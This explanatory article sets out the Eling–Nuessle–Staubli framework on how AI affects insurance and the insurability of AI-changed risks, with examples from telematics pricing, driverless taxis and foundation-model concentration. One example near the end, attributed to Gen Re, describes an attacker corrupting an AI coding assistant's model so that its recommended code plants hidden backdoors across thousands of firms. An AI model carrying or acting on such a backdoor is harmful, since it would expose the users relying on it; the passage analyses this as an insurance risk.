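# The Eling–Nuessle–Staubli framework: AI in the insurance business and the insurability of AI risks

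## What does the framework ask, and what makes a risk insurable?

The Eling–Nuessle–Staubli framework is a method for judging how artificial intelligence (AI) affects insurance. Martin Eling, an insurance economist at the University of St. Gallen in Switzerland, set it out with Davide Nuessle and Julian Staubli in *The impact of artificial intelligence along the insurance value chain…*. *Geneva Papers on Risk and Insurance* published the paper online in February 2021 and in print in 2022.

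In this framework, a risk is insurable if private insurers can cover it on terms that both they and their customers accept. Eling, Nuessle and Staubli conclude that risks become easier to insure when insurers use AI, though it is an open question whether society will accept how much insurers then know about their customers. They also conclude that when AI spreads through the rest of the economy, in cars for instance, it changes the risks themselves, and that many of those changes make insurance harder to provide.

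### How insurance works

*AIDS and the Limits of Insurability* (Hammond and Shapiro, 1986) describes insurance as a technique for moving the cost of losses from the victims to the whole insured group, so that each member pays the average loss. This works because averages vary less than single cases. Suppose a house has a 1-in-100 chance each year of a fire that costs $300,000. The expected loss is $3,000 a year, but the owner will lose either nothing or $300,000, and the standard deviation (the usual measure of spread) is about $30,000. If an insurer covers n such houses and the fires are independent, the standard deviation of the average loss per house is about $30,000 divided by the square root of n. That is about $3,000 for 100 houses, as large as the expected loss, and about $300 for 10,000 houses.

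Pooling reduces risk mainly because the losses are independent. If the losses of any two houses have a correlation of ρ, the variance of the average loss is σ²/n + (1 − 1/n)ρσ², where σ is the standard deviation for one house. As the pool grows, this variance falls towards ρσ² rather than zero. With a correlation of only 0.01, the standard deviation of the average never falls below about $3,000, so an insurer with a million such houses is no safer, per house, than one with 100 independent ones.

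In *Insurability of Cyber Risk*, Biener, Eling and Wirfs (2015) build the premium from the expected loss, a loading for the insurer's expenses, and safety loadings for two kinds of uncertainty. Claims fluctuate from year to year even if the insurer knows the true odds, and the insurer may also have the odds wrong. Selling more policies does not reduce the second kind of uncertainty, because the same error affects every policy. The premium must also give a return on the capital that the insurer holds against bad years. New risks tend to be expensive to insure because there is little data on them, which makes the loadings large.

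An insurer that holds too much of one risk can pass some of it to a reinsurer. In return for a premium, the reinsurer agrees to bear all or part of the losses under policies that the insurer has sold, as Swiss Re's *The benefit of global diversification* explains. According to Swiss Re's *The essential guide to reinsurance*, a reinsurer spreads its portfolio over regions and types of risk and may pass some of it to other reinsurers or to investors in the capital markets. But Cutler and Zeckhauser point out that if a risk is large in aggregate, the reinsurance industry as a whole may lack the capital to cover the loss, and insurance may then become unavailable.

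Adverse selection can also make a risk harder to insure. It is the tendency of people with higher risk to buy more cover when the insurer cannot tell them apart from those with lower risk. Suppose half the customers have an expected loss of $1,000 and the other half $3,000, and the insurer charges everyone $2,000. The low-risk customers are paying double their expected loss, so some of them leave. The average loss among the remaining customers rises, the insurer raises the premium, and more low-risk customers leave. Hammond and Shapiro note that some subsidy between customers is inevitable in practice, and that it becomes a problem when it is large enough to drive out the low-risk customers. In extreme cases, adverse selection can ruin the insurer. Insurers usually respond by sorting customers into classes with similar risk, as life insurers did when they began to price smokers and non-smokers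 separately.

Moral hazard is the tendency to take less care once insurance covers a loss. It ranges from leaving the back door unlocked to, in the extreme case, arson by the owner. This behaviour changes the loss probabilities the insurer used to set the premium. Insurers respond with deductibles (the first part of each loss, which the customer bears), inspections, and discounts for careful behaviour.

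### Berliner's nine criteria

Baruch Berliner, who worked at the Swiss Reinsurance Company in Zurich, turned such considerations into a checklist of nine criteria in his 1982 book *Limits of Insurability of Risks*. The first five are actuarial, the next two concern the market and the last two concern society.

1. Randomness of loss occurrence. Losses must strike independently of one another, at a rate the insurer can predict, and largely outside the customer's control. A burst pipe in one flat fits well. A river flood that fills every cellar in the street on the same night does not.
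2. Maximum possible loss. The insurer must be able to survive the largest loss that one event could cause. For fire cover on a single house this is easy to work out: it is roughly the cost of rebuilding.
3. Average loss per event. This should be moderate, as with a cracked windscreen.
4. Loss exposure. Losses must occur often enough for the insurer to pool them and estimate their rate. The name is a little misleading, since "exposure" in ordinary insurance talk means the amount at stake, while this criterion concerns the time between losses. Scraped bumpers pass and meteorite strikes fail. Oddly, a fall in the number of accidents counts against a risk here.
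5. Information asymmetry. Adverse selection and moral hazard must not be excessive. Berliner's list treats the two as one criterion, though the first arises before the customer signs and the second afterwards. A smoker who applies as a non-smoker is a case of the first; a cyclist who buys theft cover and stops bothering with the good lock is a case of the second.
6. Insurance premium. It must cover the insurer's costs, including a return on capital, and customers must be able to afford it. A one-year life policy for a person of 100 would fail, because a fair price would be a large fraction of the payout.
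7. Cover limits. The most that the policy will pay must be acceptable to the buyer. A travel policy that pays up to $500 for lost luggage suits most tourists and is nearly useless to a photographer.
8. Public policy. The cover must agree with society's values, which rules out policies on trivial risks and policies that reward crime. Life insurance on a stranger, for example, would amount to a bet on that person's death.
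9. Legal restrictions. The law must allow the cover. Many countries forbid insurance against regulatory fines, so a restaurant there can insure its kitchen against fire but not itself against a fine from the hygiene inspector.

The list contains no thresholds, so two competent people could read words such as "manageable", "moderate" and "acceptable" differently and disagree about the same risk. Hammond and Shapiro remark that the criteria are not independent. An insurer worried about the maximum possible loss can lower the cover limit, which helps with criterion 2 but hurts with criterion 7. An insurer unsure of the odds can charge a larger loading, but that makes the cover less affordable. So an insurer may still cover a risk that fails one criterion, at a high price or for a small amount, which is how Hammond and Shapiro explain the existence of earthquake and war-risk cover. Insurability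 also depends on the buyer, because a sale is possible whenever the customer will pay more than the insurer's minimum price, and customers who are frightened enough will pay a great deal.

The societal criteria can make a risk more or less insurable. Hammond and Shapiro, writing early in the AIDS epidemic, reported that nine US states required health insurers to share the cost of covering people whom the normal market had turned away. California and Wisconsin had barred insurers from using the HIV antibody test to decide whom to cover. Hammond and Shapiro expected insurers to turn to proxies, which are other facts about a person that tend to go with the forbidden one. AI raises the same issue because it is good at finding proxies.

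Berliner thought that the uncertainty in a risk depends partly on what the observer knows. In *Some Thoughts on Uncertainty, the Transfer of Knowledge and Insurability* (1984), he also argued that the more a business depends on developments outside it, the wider the spread of its possible results. He was writing about economies in general, but the concern is the same as with the correlated houses.

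### The cyber precedent

Eling had already applied the nine criteria to cyber risk in a study with Biener and colleagues, which shows how much evidence this type of assessment can draw on. They searched a database of 22,075 operational losses reported between 1971 and 2009 and found 994 that met their definition of a cyber loss. The average loss was about $40 million and the median under $2 million, because a few very large losses raised the average. They also reviewed the literature and interviewed four insurers and 16 actual or potential buyers.

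Eling, Nuessle and Staubli judged three of the nine insurability criteria problematic: randomness, information asymmetry and cover limits. They had no concerns about maximum possible loss, average loss or loss exposure. Premiums were becoming less of a problem as more insurers entered the market, and the two societal criteria were also less problematic.

Even here the data did not settle the verdicts, which relied on sensible judgement. Only 16.8% of the incidents were related to a loss at another firm, which seems to suggest that losses are fairly independent. Biener and colleagues still marked randomness as problematic, because other researchers had argued that similar systems share the same weaknesses, and because the pools were small, the data scarce and the risk changing. They also marked information asymmetry as problematic, though they noted that adverse selection had no empirical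 support yet. They were comfortable with the maximum possible loss because of past losses and because insurers cap what they pay, but neither is much of a guide to an event that has not happened.

In 2018, Eling and Lehmann reviewed 84 papers and industry studies on digitalisation, the wider move of insurance to digital technology. They added a second tool, the value chain, and identified three changes that affect insurability: more information about customers, a different frequency and severity of losses, and growing dependence between connected systems. The AI paper uses both tools.

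### The value chain and the two halves of the assessment

A value chain breaks a firm down into the activities by which it makes and delivers its product. Michael Porter, the management scholar who introduced the idea in 1985, separated primary activities from those that support them. His version was for firms in general, so Eling, Nuessle and Staubli adapted it using an insurance version that Rahlfs published in 2007. Their chain runs from marketing and product design through sales, underwriting (deciding which risks to accept and at what price) and customer service to claims and the investment of the insurer's assets.

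Eling, Nuessle and Staubli first list the AI applications that matter to insurers, then place them along the value chain, and finally deduce what follows for each of Berliner's criteria. In the last step they assess AI used by insurers, such as a program that estimates repair costs from photographs, separately from risks changed by AI, such as a road full of driverless cars. They call this separation "of utmost importance". Combining the two would muddle the results, because AI can improve a criterion in one case and worsen it in the other. For instance, better data lets an insurer predict each driver's losses more accurately, while shared driving software can cause losses for many drivers at once.

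### The evidence behind the verdicts

The verdicts come from a literature review. Eling, Nuessle and Staubli searched two business and economics databases for peer-reviewed papers, published from 2000 to June 2020, whose abstracts combined an AI keyword with "insurance" or "insurer". They kept 68 of the 400 results. They then screened 2,056 further sources from the reference lists, which added 23 papers and 13 industry studies, and found nine more industry studies through a Google search. The total is 91 papers, five of them from trade journals, and 22 industry studies.

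Of the papers, 38% concern claims and 26% concern underwriting and pricing. This is to be expected, because the search terms favour work on what insurers do. Most research on how AI systems fail in hospitals or on roads would not mention insurers in its abstract. There therefore seems to be much more evidence on insurers' use of AI than on risks changed by AI, where the analysis has to rely more on examples such as the driverless car.

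The paper appeared almost two years before ChatGPT, and before generative AI (models that produce text, images or code) came into general business use. Nearly all the applications it covers are narrow AI, meaning systems trained for one specific task. Eling, Nuessle and Staubli advised insurers to concentrate on these and monitor more general systems. As of December 2026, general-purpose models work as agents and often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more.

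Unlike the cyber study, the AI paper contains no loss data. The authors call their analysis of the criteria "somewhat vague because of missing empirical evidence" and offer it as an indication of which criteria are likely to be a problem for AI. They had found no academic study that directly measured the effect of AI on adverse selection, moral hazard or risk pooling. They also concede that treating the whole insurance sector at once makes the analysis less accurate, because lines of insurance differ so much. And they leave open whether more exact pricing would improve insurers' results, because if an insurer attracts safer customers by charging them less, its claims and premium income may fall together.

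## How does AI change the work of insurers, and does it make more risks insurable?

In the AI applications that Eling, Nuessle and Staubli collected, two changes recur along the value chain: customers deal with software instead of an agent, and software takes over routine processing and some decisions. The table gives typical uses at each stage.

| Stage | AI technique | What changes | Who gains |
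|---|---|---|---|
| Marketing | Pattern detection in customer data | Offers go to people likely to want them | Mainly the insurer |
| Product development | Analysis of data from connected devices | Insurers can sell cover by the mile or by the day | Both, especially occasional users |
| Sales | Chatbots, recommendation engines | Customers can buy simple products without an agent | Customers save time, insurers save staff costs |
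| Underwriting and pricing | Prediction from driving data, images and health wearables | Fewer questions, faster decisions, more individual prices | Insurers and low-risk customers |
| Contract administration and service | Language processing, chatbots | Software answers routine queries at any hour | Both |
| Claims | Image and text analysis, anomaly detection | Software estimates damage and flags suspected fraud | Honest claimants get their money sooner, insurers lose less to fraud |
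| Asset and risk management | Prediction from market data and news | Faster research on investments and on the insurer's own risks | Mainly the insurer |
| Support functions | Document analysis, coding assistants | Staff spend less time on repetitive work | Mainly the insurer |

A few firms have gone further in using AI. Lemonade, a start-up, uses AI systems in place of brokers, underwriting agents, service staff and fraud investigators. Oscar, a health insurer, analyses claims to find doctors who often perform a given procedure, and refers customers to them. Systems that give the insurer new knowledge, as Oscar's does, are harder to build than those that speed up a known task. The most prominent use of such systems is to price cover on how customers behave, especially in motor insurance.

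If insurers compete hard, the savings from AI lower premiums; if not, shareholders keep the money. Eling, Nuessle and Staubli argue that welfare rises in both cases. That is true of savings in clerical work, but lower claims payments are not always a saving to society. If a fraud detector rejects a genuine claim, the insurer saves money that the customer should have received.

Eling, Nuessle and Staubli put particular weight on prevention. Insurers have traditionally paid after a loss, but with live data they can sometimes warn the customer beforehand. For example, if a sensor detects a slow leak under a sink, the insurer can send a plumber and avoid paying for a new floor later. Taken far enough, this would turn the insurer into a seller of risk management that also pays compensation when prevention fails. Prevention is probably the most widely shared of the gains, because avoiding a flood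 spares both the customer and the insurer a loss, while more accurate pricing may only move money from one customer to another.

### How much AI do insurers use?

The *Generative AI Market Survey* (2026) by EIOPA, the EU's insurance supervisor, covered 347 insurers in 25 countries. It found that nearly two-thirds were already using generative AI, but most were still at the proof-of-concept stage. A summary by the law firm DLA Piper, *EIOPA survey on GenAI and insurance* (2026), adds that another 23% planned to adopt it within three years. About 64% of the uses were internal, such as document analysis and coding assistants, and 36% were customer-facing.

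In the United States, the National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC), the state regulators' standard-setting body, reports that about 92% of health insurers, 88% of motor insurers, 70% of home insurers and 58% of life insurers have adopted AI or plan to. These figures are not fully comparable. The motor figure comes from a December 2022 report and, as the NAIC explains, includes firms that only plan to explore AI. The health figure is from May 2025. NAIC's *2025 Health Artificial Intelligence (AI)/Machine Learning (ML) Survey Analysis* (2025) also deliberately counted generalized linear models, an older statistical method that the motor and home surveys left out. At the time of the health survey, 84% of health insurers were already using AI or machine learning, according to InsuranceERM's *NAIC survey finds 84% of US health insurers using AI and ML* (2025).

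### The verdicts on the nine criteria

Eling, Nuessle and Staubli find that insurers' use of AI compromises none of the nine insurability criteria, except possibly public policy, because society may object to how much insurers learn.

Their case is strongest on information asymmetry. Data from cars, wearables and photographs helps insurers tell good risks from bad, which reduces adverse selection. It also reduces moral hazard, because insurers can observe behaviour and charge for it. If a driver with usage-based cover starts speeding, their premium rises at the next renewal. Without the data, all policyholders would share the cost.

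Better prediction also helps with randomness, average loss and loss exposure, to the extent that these criteria depend on how well the insurer can estimate its losses. An insurer that is more certain of the odds can reduce the safety loading in the premium and should be able to offer higher cover limits on the same capital. But prediction does not make losses independent. A hailstorm that hits 5,000 cars costs the same whether or not the cars are monitored, unless a warning gets some of them under a roof in time. The maximum possible loss therefore seems no worse with better prediction, but not clearly better.

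Eling, Nuessle and Staubli expect AI to let insurers form small groups of very similar customers. An insurer can still pool the claims of all the groups, so it loses no protection against bad luck, but it has less data on each group, which makes its estimate of the group's average loss less reliable. An AI model compensates by using data on similar customers in other groups, which works only if they really are similar.

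Automated underwriting lowers the cost of issuing a policy, which makes it possible to offer on-demand insurance for some small risks. Suppose a traveller wants to insure a camera for a weekend, and the expected loss is $2. If issuing the policy takes $15 of staff time, the insurer has to charge at least $17, and hardly anyone will buy it. If software issues it for 20 cents, the price can be near $2.20.

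Eling, Nuessle and Staubli make a similar claim for severe risks, with crop insurance against natural disasters as their example. Software that reads satellite images can assess damage to a field without a farm visit, so the insurer can settle claims sooner and more cheaply. This removes one obstacle, but the argument is weaker here than for the camera because a drought still ruins neighbouring farms at the same time, and the insurer still needs the capital or reinsurance to pay them all.

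Legal restrictions include privacy law, such as the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, which insurers must comply with to use AI at all. It is hard to see this compliance as something that AI improves.

The requirement that premiums be affordable should arguably be a second exception, besides public policy. The same paper says that high-risk customers will pay more once insurers price individually, and that this may conflict with the requirement. How serious the conflict is depends on what those customers would have paid without AI.

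### Who loses from accurate classification?

Suppose a market has equal numbers of low-risk and high-risk customers. Low-risk customers cost the insurer $200 a year and will pay at most $300 for cover. High-risk customers cost $1,000 and will pay that much. If we ignore expenses, an insurer that cannot tell them apart must charge everyone $600 to break even. The low-risk customers then leave, and the premium for those who remain rises to $1,000.

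If the insurer now gets an accurate classifier, it offers cover to the good risks at $200. They return, each $100 better off than without insurance, while the bad risks still pay $1,000. Half the market becomes insurable again and nobody is worse off, so this example shows the framework's claim at its strongest.

The result changes if the law requires everyone to buy cover and all insurers charge the common $600. Classification then lowers the premium by $400 for each good risk and raises it by $400 for each bad risk. No one gains cover, and some of the bad risks may be unable to afford the increase.

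A common pool can also last without compulsory insurance if bad risks are rare. If they make up a share s of customers, the common premium is 200 + 800s dollars. Good risks stay as long as the premium is at most $300, which means s can be at most one in eight. With one bad risk in ten, the premium is $280 and everyone buys. Classifying customers by risk then saves nine out of ten people $80 each and costs the tenth $720.

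So bad risks lose from classification only if the common pool would have survived without it. Better AI makes the pool less likely to survive, because a single rival that can recognise the good risks will attract them with a lower price. An insurer that would prefer to keep the common premium may then have to classify too, unless the law bans the practice for all insurers, as California and Wisconsin did with the HIV test.

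### Evidence from monitored drivers

Motor insurance offers a good test of the arguments about information asymmetry, because insurers can compare how people drive with the claims they later make. Jin and Vasserman (2019), in *Buying Data from Consumers*, studied a large US insurer using data from 2012 to 2016 on more than a million drivers in 22 states. New customers could plug a device into their car that tracked mileage, speed, night driving and harsh braking for up to six months. Volunteers received an average discount of 4.6% for joining, then a lasting discount or surcharge based on their score. Only about 10–20% of drivers completed the programme.

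Monitored drivers may have fewer claims because careful people volunteer or because monitoring makes people drive more carefully. To isolate the second effect, Jin and Vasserman compared each monitored driver's claims during monitoring with the same driver's claims in the following year, and subtracted the change among unmonitored drivers. Claims were 23% lower during monitoring. Drivers used the device for only 142 days on average, so a fully monitored half-year would have about 30% fewer claims. In later periods the two groups' claims moved in parallel, which supports the view that monitoring reduced claims.

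This is good evidence that monitoring reduces moral hazard. But claims rose again after the device was removed, so the insurer benefited from safer driving only during monitoring. Jin and Vasserman report that Soleymanian, Weinberg and Zhu (2017), in *Sensor Data, Privacy, and Behavioral Tracking*, found a similar effect in driving records from a US programme of this kind, with less unsafe driving but no fall in the distance driven.

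The insurer also learned more about its customers from monitoring. The change in behaviour explained only 64% of the gap in claims between monitored and unmonitored drivers, so the volunteers were safer to begin with. A driver whose score was one standard deviation worse than average made 29% more claims in the next period, after allowing for age, vehicle, record and the other facts the insurer already used. The best fifth of drivers who finished monitoring had 60% fewer claims than the unmonitored drivers, and the worst fifth had 40% more.

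Jin and Vasserman estimate a modest total gain of about $13 per driver a year, or 1.7% of the premium. Nearly two-thirds of that came from safer driving, so more accurate pricing accounts for only about $5. The gain was small partly because liability cover was compulsory in every state they studied. Few low-risk drivers can have left the market, so better classification could bring back hardly anyone. The study supports the framework on adverse selection and moral hazard, but it does not test whether AI gets uninsured people into cover.

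The estimate covers only drivers who volunteered for monitoring. People who expect to improve under monitoring have more reason to volunteer, so the effect on the average driver may be smaller. The average customer would pay $93 to avoid monitoring, which NBER's *Voluntary Self-Monitoring in the Auto Insurance Market* (2021) tentatively attributes to privacy concerns or the effort of driving more carefully.

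The insurer did not raise its prices for unmonitored drivers when it introduced the programme, but its competitors lost safer customers and profits. They would probably raise premiums for the riskier drivers who remained. The $13 does not include this effect, because Jin and Vasserman held baseline prices fixed. Since no other insurer could see the safe drivers' scores, the monitoring firm could undercut its rivals and still earn a larger margin, so these drivers did not receive the full benefit of their own data.

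### Affordability, privacy and discrimination

More recent figures come from the Maryland Insurance Administration, which in December 2024 surveyed 18 insurers with 81% of the state's motor market. Sixteen of them ran telematics programmes, which price cover using driving data. All 16 described the process as fully automated, though one said it involved no AI. According to the regulator's *Telematics Survey Report* (2025), enrolment rose from 9.5% of policies in 2021 to 13.2% in 2023. Among policies whose price could change at renewal, the driving score lowered the rate for 31% in 2023 and raised it for 24%. The rest saw no change, in part because some had not yet come up for renewal.

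In testimony to the state legislature in 2026, the Maryland Insurance Administration described the 31% as the chance that enrolling would lower a customer's premium. That description is slightly unfair, because the figure counts renewals and would miss a discount for signing up. The administration also reported numerous complaints from customers who did not understand or accept their increases. An accurate price that customers don't accept is still a problem for the public policy criterion.

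The programmes can record intimate data on location, route, phone handling and seatbelt use. Many of the insurers keep this data for between 5 and 25 years, and a few keep it indefinitely. Nine of the 16 had a written governance programme for the algorithms or AI involved. Maryland forbids insurers, with a few exceptions, to make monitoring a condition of cover, and every programme requires the policyholder's consent. But if safe drivers are the ones who volunteer, refusal is a sign of higher risk, and insurers could in time charge more to drivers who refuse, which would weaken the protection that consent offers.

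Discrimination is harder to assess. *Artificial Intelligence and Insurance Regulation*, a review of insurers' AI use and the US rules on it, raises the concern that AI could discriminate against customers and expose insurers to liability. Eling, Nuessle and Staubli give an example from outside insurance, an Amazon recruiting algorithm that was biased against women who applied for software jobs. Similar bias can arise in insurance because a model that is not given a customer's income or race may still use proxies for them. For example, the insurer in Jin and Vasserman's study monitored night driving. If night driving predicts accidents, a higher price for it is accurate, but hospital cleaners on night shifts, who cannot choose when to drive to work, would also pay that price. Customers can also be excluded before an insurer quotes them a price, and *Creating ethics guidelines for artificial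 intelligence and big data analytics customers* (2021) lists exclusion as an issue as early as market research.

The Consumer Federation of America (2025), an advocacy group, accepts that telematics could, in theory, be much fairer than pricing on marital status, job title or credit score, but it complains that insurers exaggerate the savings and still use those factors. The insurers' trade association, APCIA (2025), replies that customers may get a discount and receive live feedback that helps them drive more safely. Jin and Vasserman's results support the point about safer driving, but they don't resolve the complaint about the other factors, because the insurer they studied added the driving score to a formula that already included credit history.

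Much of this dispute is about facts that insurers could supply. In a November 2025 letter, the Consumer Federation of America asked the Maryland regulator to collect data on the average size of the increases and decreases and on participants' incomes.

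## Why could AI make some risks harder to insure?

Eling, Nuessle and Staubli's verdicts on the risks that AI changes are nearly the reverse of their verdicts on insurers' own AI tools. They call eight of the nine criteria problematic for these risks. The exception is legal restrictions, provided that a clear legal framework settles questions such as whether the passenger, the carmaker or the software developer pays for a crash.

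Eling, Nuessle and Staubli base most of their reasoning on driverless cars. They expect accidents to become much rarer, which would make the loss exposure criterion harder to meet. But a software breakdown or a hacking attack could set off a series of accidents. Losses would then no longer be independent, so the randomness criterion would be harder to meet, and the maximum possible loss would rise. The average loss per event would rise too, since one event could involve thousands of cars. Customers would need high cover limits and insurers would charge high premiums for them, making both market criteria, cover limits and premiums, harder to meet.

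The other two verdicts have less support. On public policy, Eling, Nuessle and Staubli raise moral dilemmas, such as whether a malfunctioning car should hit a child or a group of adults, and note that a firm and its customers may disagree about what is fair. They say less about information asymmetry, but a developer plausibly knows far more about the weaknesses of its software than the insurer does.

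Accumulation risk is insurers' term for the danger that one cause produces losses for many policyholders at once. It was already a major concern in the cyber study by Biener and colleagues, and the argument that AI could make some risks harder to insure depends mainly on it.

### How safer cars could cost more to insure

Suppose an insurer covers 10,000 cars with human drivers, and each car has a 5% chance a year of a $10,000 loss. The insurer expects 500 accidents a year, or $5 million in claims. Because the accidents are independent, the total varies little from year to year. Even the 1-in-200-year loss, the amount that claims exceed in 0.5% of years, is about $5.6 million.

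Now suppose all the cars switch to the same driving software. The chance of an ordinary accident falls to 0.5%, so the insurer expects 50 of them, costing $0.5 million. But there is also a 1% chance each year that the software fails and half the fleet crashes, which costs $50 million. That adds $0.5 million to the expected loss, for a total of $1 million. Because such a failure happens about once in 100 years, the 1-in-200-year loss now includes one and comes to about $50.5 million.

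The insurer must hold capital to cover the gap between the expected loss and the 1-in-200-year loss. If that capital costs 10% a year and we ignore other expenses, the premiums are as follows.

| | Human drivers | One shared software system | Five independent systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected loss | $5m | $1m | $1m |
| 1-in-200-year loss | $5.6m | $50.5m | $10.6m |
| Capital needed | $0.6m | $49.5m | $9.6m |
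| Premium per car | $506 | $595 | $196 |

With one shared system, the expected loss falls by four-fifths, but the premium rises by almost a fifth, to $595. Only $100 of that pays for expected claims, and the rest pays for capital that goes unused in 99 years out of 100.

The remedy Eling, Nuessle and Staubli suggest is a variety of AI systems, as shown in the last column. Each of the five systems drives 2,000 cars, so a failure costs $10 million, and each has an independent 1% chance of failing in a given year. Some system fails about once in 20 years, but two fail in the same year only about once in 1,000 years. The insurer therefore needs enough capital to cover one $10 million failure instead of one $50 million failure.

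The remedy works only if the systems are independent. Five brands that rely on the same cloud provider or software library could still fail together. A city that chose its software by insurance premium could also end up with far more crashes. In this example, ordinary accidents under the five systems could rise from 50 a year to about 450 before the premium reached that of the single system.

The example also assumes that the insurer bears the whole risk. Reinsurance would lower the premium, and for a $50 million loss it should be easy enough to find. But if the same software drove ten million cars, a failure with the same average loss per car would cost $50 billion, and reinsurers could not spread that risk by covering more fleets that run the same software.

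### What driverless taxis have shown so far

The prediction that accidents would become rarer has held up well. Waymo, the Alphabet subsidiary that runs driverless taxis in several US cities, had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. Its cars were involved in 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, 82% fewer than the estimated 3.77 for human drivers. Their rate of crashes with serious injuries or deaths was 95% lower.

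These are Waymo's own figures. To compare its cars with human drivers, the company starts from crashes reported to the police, weights them towards the parts of each city where its cars drive most, and raises the human injury rate because about 32% of injury crashes go unreported to them. Without that last adjustment, the reduction would still be about 74%. But the comparison leaves out freeways, and Quartz (2026) notes that the cars travel only on roads Waymo has mapped in advance.

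Liability claims are closer to what an insurer pays. In a first study with Swiss Re, Waymo (2023) found no bodily injury claims in 3.8 million miles. In a larger study of 25.3 million miles, the cars had nine property damage claims and two bodily injury claims, where human drivers would have had 78 and 26, according to Waymo figures quoted by Human Progress. Both injury claims were still open. Waymo (2024) also compared its cars with recent models that have features such as automatic emergency braking, and still found 86% fewer property damage claims and 90% fewer injury claims. Two injury claims are few for setting a rate, but the gap is too large to attribute to chance.

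An independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety also found that Waymo's driverless cars crashed less often than human drivers. Over about 50 million miles from 2021 to 2024, they had 68% fewer police-reportable crashes per mile, according to Benzinga's *Waymo Robotaxis Crashed 68% Less Than Human Drivers in Three Major Cities* (2026). In Austin, though, Waymo's crash rate was higher than that of human drivers.

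Evidence on shared failures is more mixed. In June 2026, Waymo recalled more than 3,800 cars, nearly its whole fleet, after its cars drove into freeway construction zones at least 13 times (ABC7 San Francisco, *Waymo pulls nearly 3,900 robotaxis*, 2026). It also updated the software and paused freeway rides (Miller, *Waymo recalls nearly 4,000 robotaxis after cars enter freeway work zones*, 2026).

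A similar problem arose in the autumn. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, counts eight closed-lane incidents between October 1 and November 6 and three more on November 9. California then barred the cars from its freeways, and Waymo stopped freeway rides across the country. It issued two recalls, one for the closed-lane problem and one for cars that failed to stay stopped for police hand signals. Each recall apparently covered all 4,488 cars.

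So a single defect can be present in every car at once. But this one caused trouble only when a car came to a closed lane, so it led to 11 incidents over about six weeks rather than thousands in an afternoon. Waymo reported no collisions or injuries from them, and it was able to take the whole fleet off the freeways before any occurred. Shared software makes such a response easy, since a repair can reach every car as quickly as a fault can. For an insurer, a defect of this type seems closer to a few weeks of higher claims than to the $50 million failure in the example.

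A failure in the Chinese city of Wuhan came closer to that. On the evening of March 31, 2026, between 80 and 100 driverless taxis run by Baidu's Apollo Go service stopped on main roads. 凤凰网科技's *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026) attributes this to a lost connection with the company's cloud platform, which triggered a safety routine that stops the car where it is. Several cars behind them could not brake in time and rear-ended the vehicle in front, and one passenger was stuck on an elevated road for nearly two hours. According to FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026), the police reported no injuries, and Baidu had still not published the exact cause by September.

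FintecDaily also mentions that Waymo's cars stopped in San Francisco in December 2025, when a power cut knocked out the traffic lights. *Waymo robotaxis stalled and caught fire on July 4* (Popa, 2026) reports that some Waymo cars ran out of charge and blocked traffic there in July 2026.

In Wuhan and in the San Francisco blackout, the driverless taxis stopped because their designers had chosen stopping as the safe response to trouble. Stopped cars cause traffic jams, refunds and minor damage, but a hundred cars moving with faulty brakes could cause a hundred sets of injuries, which a liability insurer would pay for. Driverless taxis have so far caused no known simultaneous injuries on that scale, so the prediction about dependence is right for service interruptions but untested for the losses that would cost a motor insurer most.

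Interruptions can still be expensive. Apollo Go's service in Wuhan was down for about four months before a partial restart. San Vicente (2026) reports in *La Chine autorise de nouveau la circulation des robotaxis* that China also suspended permits for driverless taxis for several months. A failure at one operator may therefore cause its competitors to lose business too.

Waymo's mileage is of little use for estimating the chance of a fleet-wide crash. Its 271 million miles include about 180 injury crashes, enough to estimate the ordinary crash rate. But for a failure that affects the whole fleet, each year of operation is closer to a single observation, however far the cars drive. Five years without such a failure would be 95% likely if its yearly chance were 1%, and still 59% likely if it were 10%. An insurer can't use five clean years to tell which chance is right, though the two call for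 very different premiums.

### When many firms depend on one model

Many firms build their own products on the same foundation model, a large general-purpose AI model. If a law firm, a hospital and an online shop all use one, a single fault in it could cause losses at all three, even if they have nothing else in common. An insurer could think its portfolio was well spread and then find that a third of its customers relied on the same model. Car insurers are less exposed to this problem because cars have different makers and drive in different cities.

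Leung, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk*, treat this concentration as the hardest case. They compared 55 AI threats with 26 insurance products and exclusions, relying mainly on insurers' public statements about their cover. They judged many of the threats insurable. For example, facts invented by a chatbot pass all six insurability tests, which they condensed from Berliner's list, because such errors usually affect one customer at a time.

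The risk from many customers relying on the same foundation model fails three of the six criteria for insurability. Losses are not independent, because a failure exposes every customer using that model at once. The maximum loss has no clear bound, because the number of users is large and growing. Leung and colleagues also argue that no customer would pay a premium that covered the worst case. The risk meets the criteria for randomness, since nobody chooses when a failure happens, and moral hazard, since customers don't control the provider. It partly meets the requirement that insurers can estimate the odds, because providers publish reports on past outages, but the record is short.

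AI faults may be harder to insure than hurricanes, which insurers cover even though they also cause thousands of claims at once. Leung and colleagues argue that a hurricane is an outside event with a measurable strength. A model can start giving bad answers to one kind of question after an update, with no outside event to identify or measure. Geography probably matters at least as much. An insurer can spread its hurricane risk by covering houses in both Florida and Japan, but a model's customers in both places would suffer the same fault on the same day.

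This difference affects the remedies. A catastrophe bond, for example, pays an insurer from investors' money when a defined event occurs, such as a storm above a certain strength. Leung and colleagues say that nobody has agreed on an equivalent event for AI, since an outage or the withdrawal of a model may not match the losses that insurers have to pay. They expect simpler measures first, such as providers agreeing by contract to cover some claims and customers keeping a second model ready. Mutual insurers owned by firms in one industry might follow, then shared reinsurance pools, with catastrophe bonds and government backstops last. They found no product on the market that covered this accumulation of losses across many customers.

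Eling, Nuessle and Staubli seem to understate the problem of moral hazard. A firm can't prevent a fault at its provider, but it chooses the provider and decides whether to pay for a backup. If the firm is insured, it has less reason to pay for one.

The reinsurer Gen Re worked through an example of this problem in August 2026. An insurer has 10,000 cyber policies, each with a $15,000 annual premium and a $2 million limit, so it collects $150 million a year. In an ordinary year, about 2% of customers have a contained incident costing $250,000 on average, for a total of $50 million. But 4,000 of the customers use the same AI coding assistant, and an attacker corrupts its underlying model so that the code it recommends contains a hidden way into their systems. If the attacker used it against all 4,000 at once, the insurer could owe $8 billion, or about 53 years of premiums.

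### How much does rarity matter?

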